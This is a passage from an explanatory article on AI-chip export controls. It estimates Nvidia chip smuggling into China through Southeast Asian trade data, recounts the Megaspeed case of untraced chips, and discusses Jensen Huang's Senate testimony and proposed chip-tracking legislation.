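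The rule disrupted business almost at once. Nvidia reportedly told manufacturers to halt shipments of AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and banks paused loans for data centres with Chinese tenants, according to Nanos and colleagues. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's statements about whether earlier data-centre deals were legal could be challenged. Companies had invested based on advice that BIS first gave in 2009 and had no warning of the exact threshold.

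An export rule still leaves a large gap because it does not reach chips that never leave the country. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

### How many chips are smuggled

SemiAnalysis estimates that there are more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips in China. It tracked how many chips manufacturers ship, compared that with the data centres it could find outside China, and found too few data centres for the chips.

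The detailed tracking is private, but Nanos and colleagues published some supporting trade data. Taiwan records a server's first destination, while China records where it was made. A server that travels from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China appears as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's figures and as an import from Taiwan in China's. The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value that Taiwan reports exporting to China.

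Ordinary servers, which are legal to sell, can take the same route. The analysts looked at prices to separate them from AI servers. Shipments through Indonesia and Malaysia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 per machine, about what an eight-chip AI server costs. They put the value of suspicious trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. If all of it was eight-chip servers at $400,000 each, that would be:

$11 billion ÷ $400,000 × 8 ≈ 220,000 chips

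With servers and cooling, those chips would draw 0.3 to 0.4 gigawatts, roughly a quarter of the estimate. Smuggling in earlier years could explain some of the rest, and SemiAnalysis believes even more chips reach China through the United States. But outsiders cannot check most of the 1.5 gigawatts. Licensed H200s may also inflate the trade gap slightly, because they too start in Taiwan and pass through another country.

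Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs* puts the total at up to 1.5 million chips, but that estimate allows only one kilowatt per chip. A B200 alone uses that much, before counting its server and cooling.

Even cautious estimates of smuggling are far larger than legal trade. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that only about 40,000 licensed H200s had entered mainland China by November. Their computing power is 6 percent of Epoch AI's median estimate of what smugglers had brought in by the end of 2025. Grunewald thinks smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. If so, officials have spent a year debating conditions for licensed sales, which supply less computing power than either smuggling or rental.

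Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented Nvidia chips to Alibaba and others, shows how hard it is to trace even the chips that investigators know about. It imported at least 136,000 of them between 2023 and November 2025. The US government asked Nvidia to locate them. Nvidia found about 86,000 but could not find the other 50,000, which is more than all the licensed H200s on the Chinese mainland. It later said that visits to more warehouses had accounted for “substantially” all of them. But two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg that they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

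Nvidia said it had cut Megaspeed off in 2025, but Bloomberg found that Megaspeed went on to import another $787 million of Nvidia chips (reported in Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). A seller has the best records of its own shipments, but it is a poor choice to audit its own customer because it has a lot to lose from finding a problem.

Officials could sometimes spot suspicious purchases by checking a list of large orders against a list of power connections. A Bangkok company called OBON reportedly received at least $2.5 billion of servers, which would need more than 100 megawatts. All of Thailand's data centres have only a few hundred megawatts between them, so an official who made this check could have asked where OBON planned to run the servers.

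Huang said for years that he had seen no evidence of diversion, but on 3 December he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In a written statement, he added that he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them, and that no company could stop smuggling alone. Days earlier, Nvidia had said it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for government audits.

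The Chip Security Act, another of the bills attached to the defence package, would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sold abroad. Tracking would have helped settle the argument over Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. It would not show whether a Chinese customer was using the other 86,000 over the internet, because those chips would be where Megaspeed said they were.
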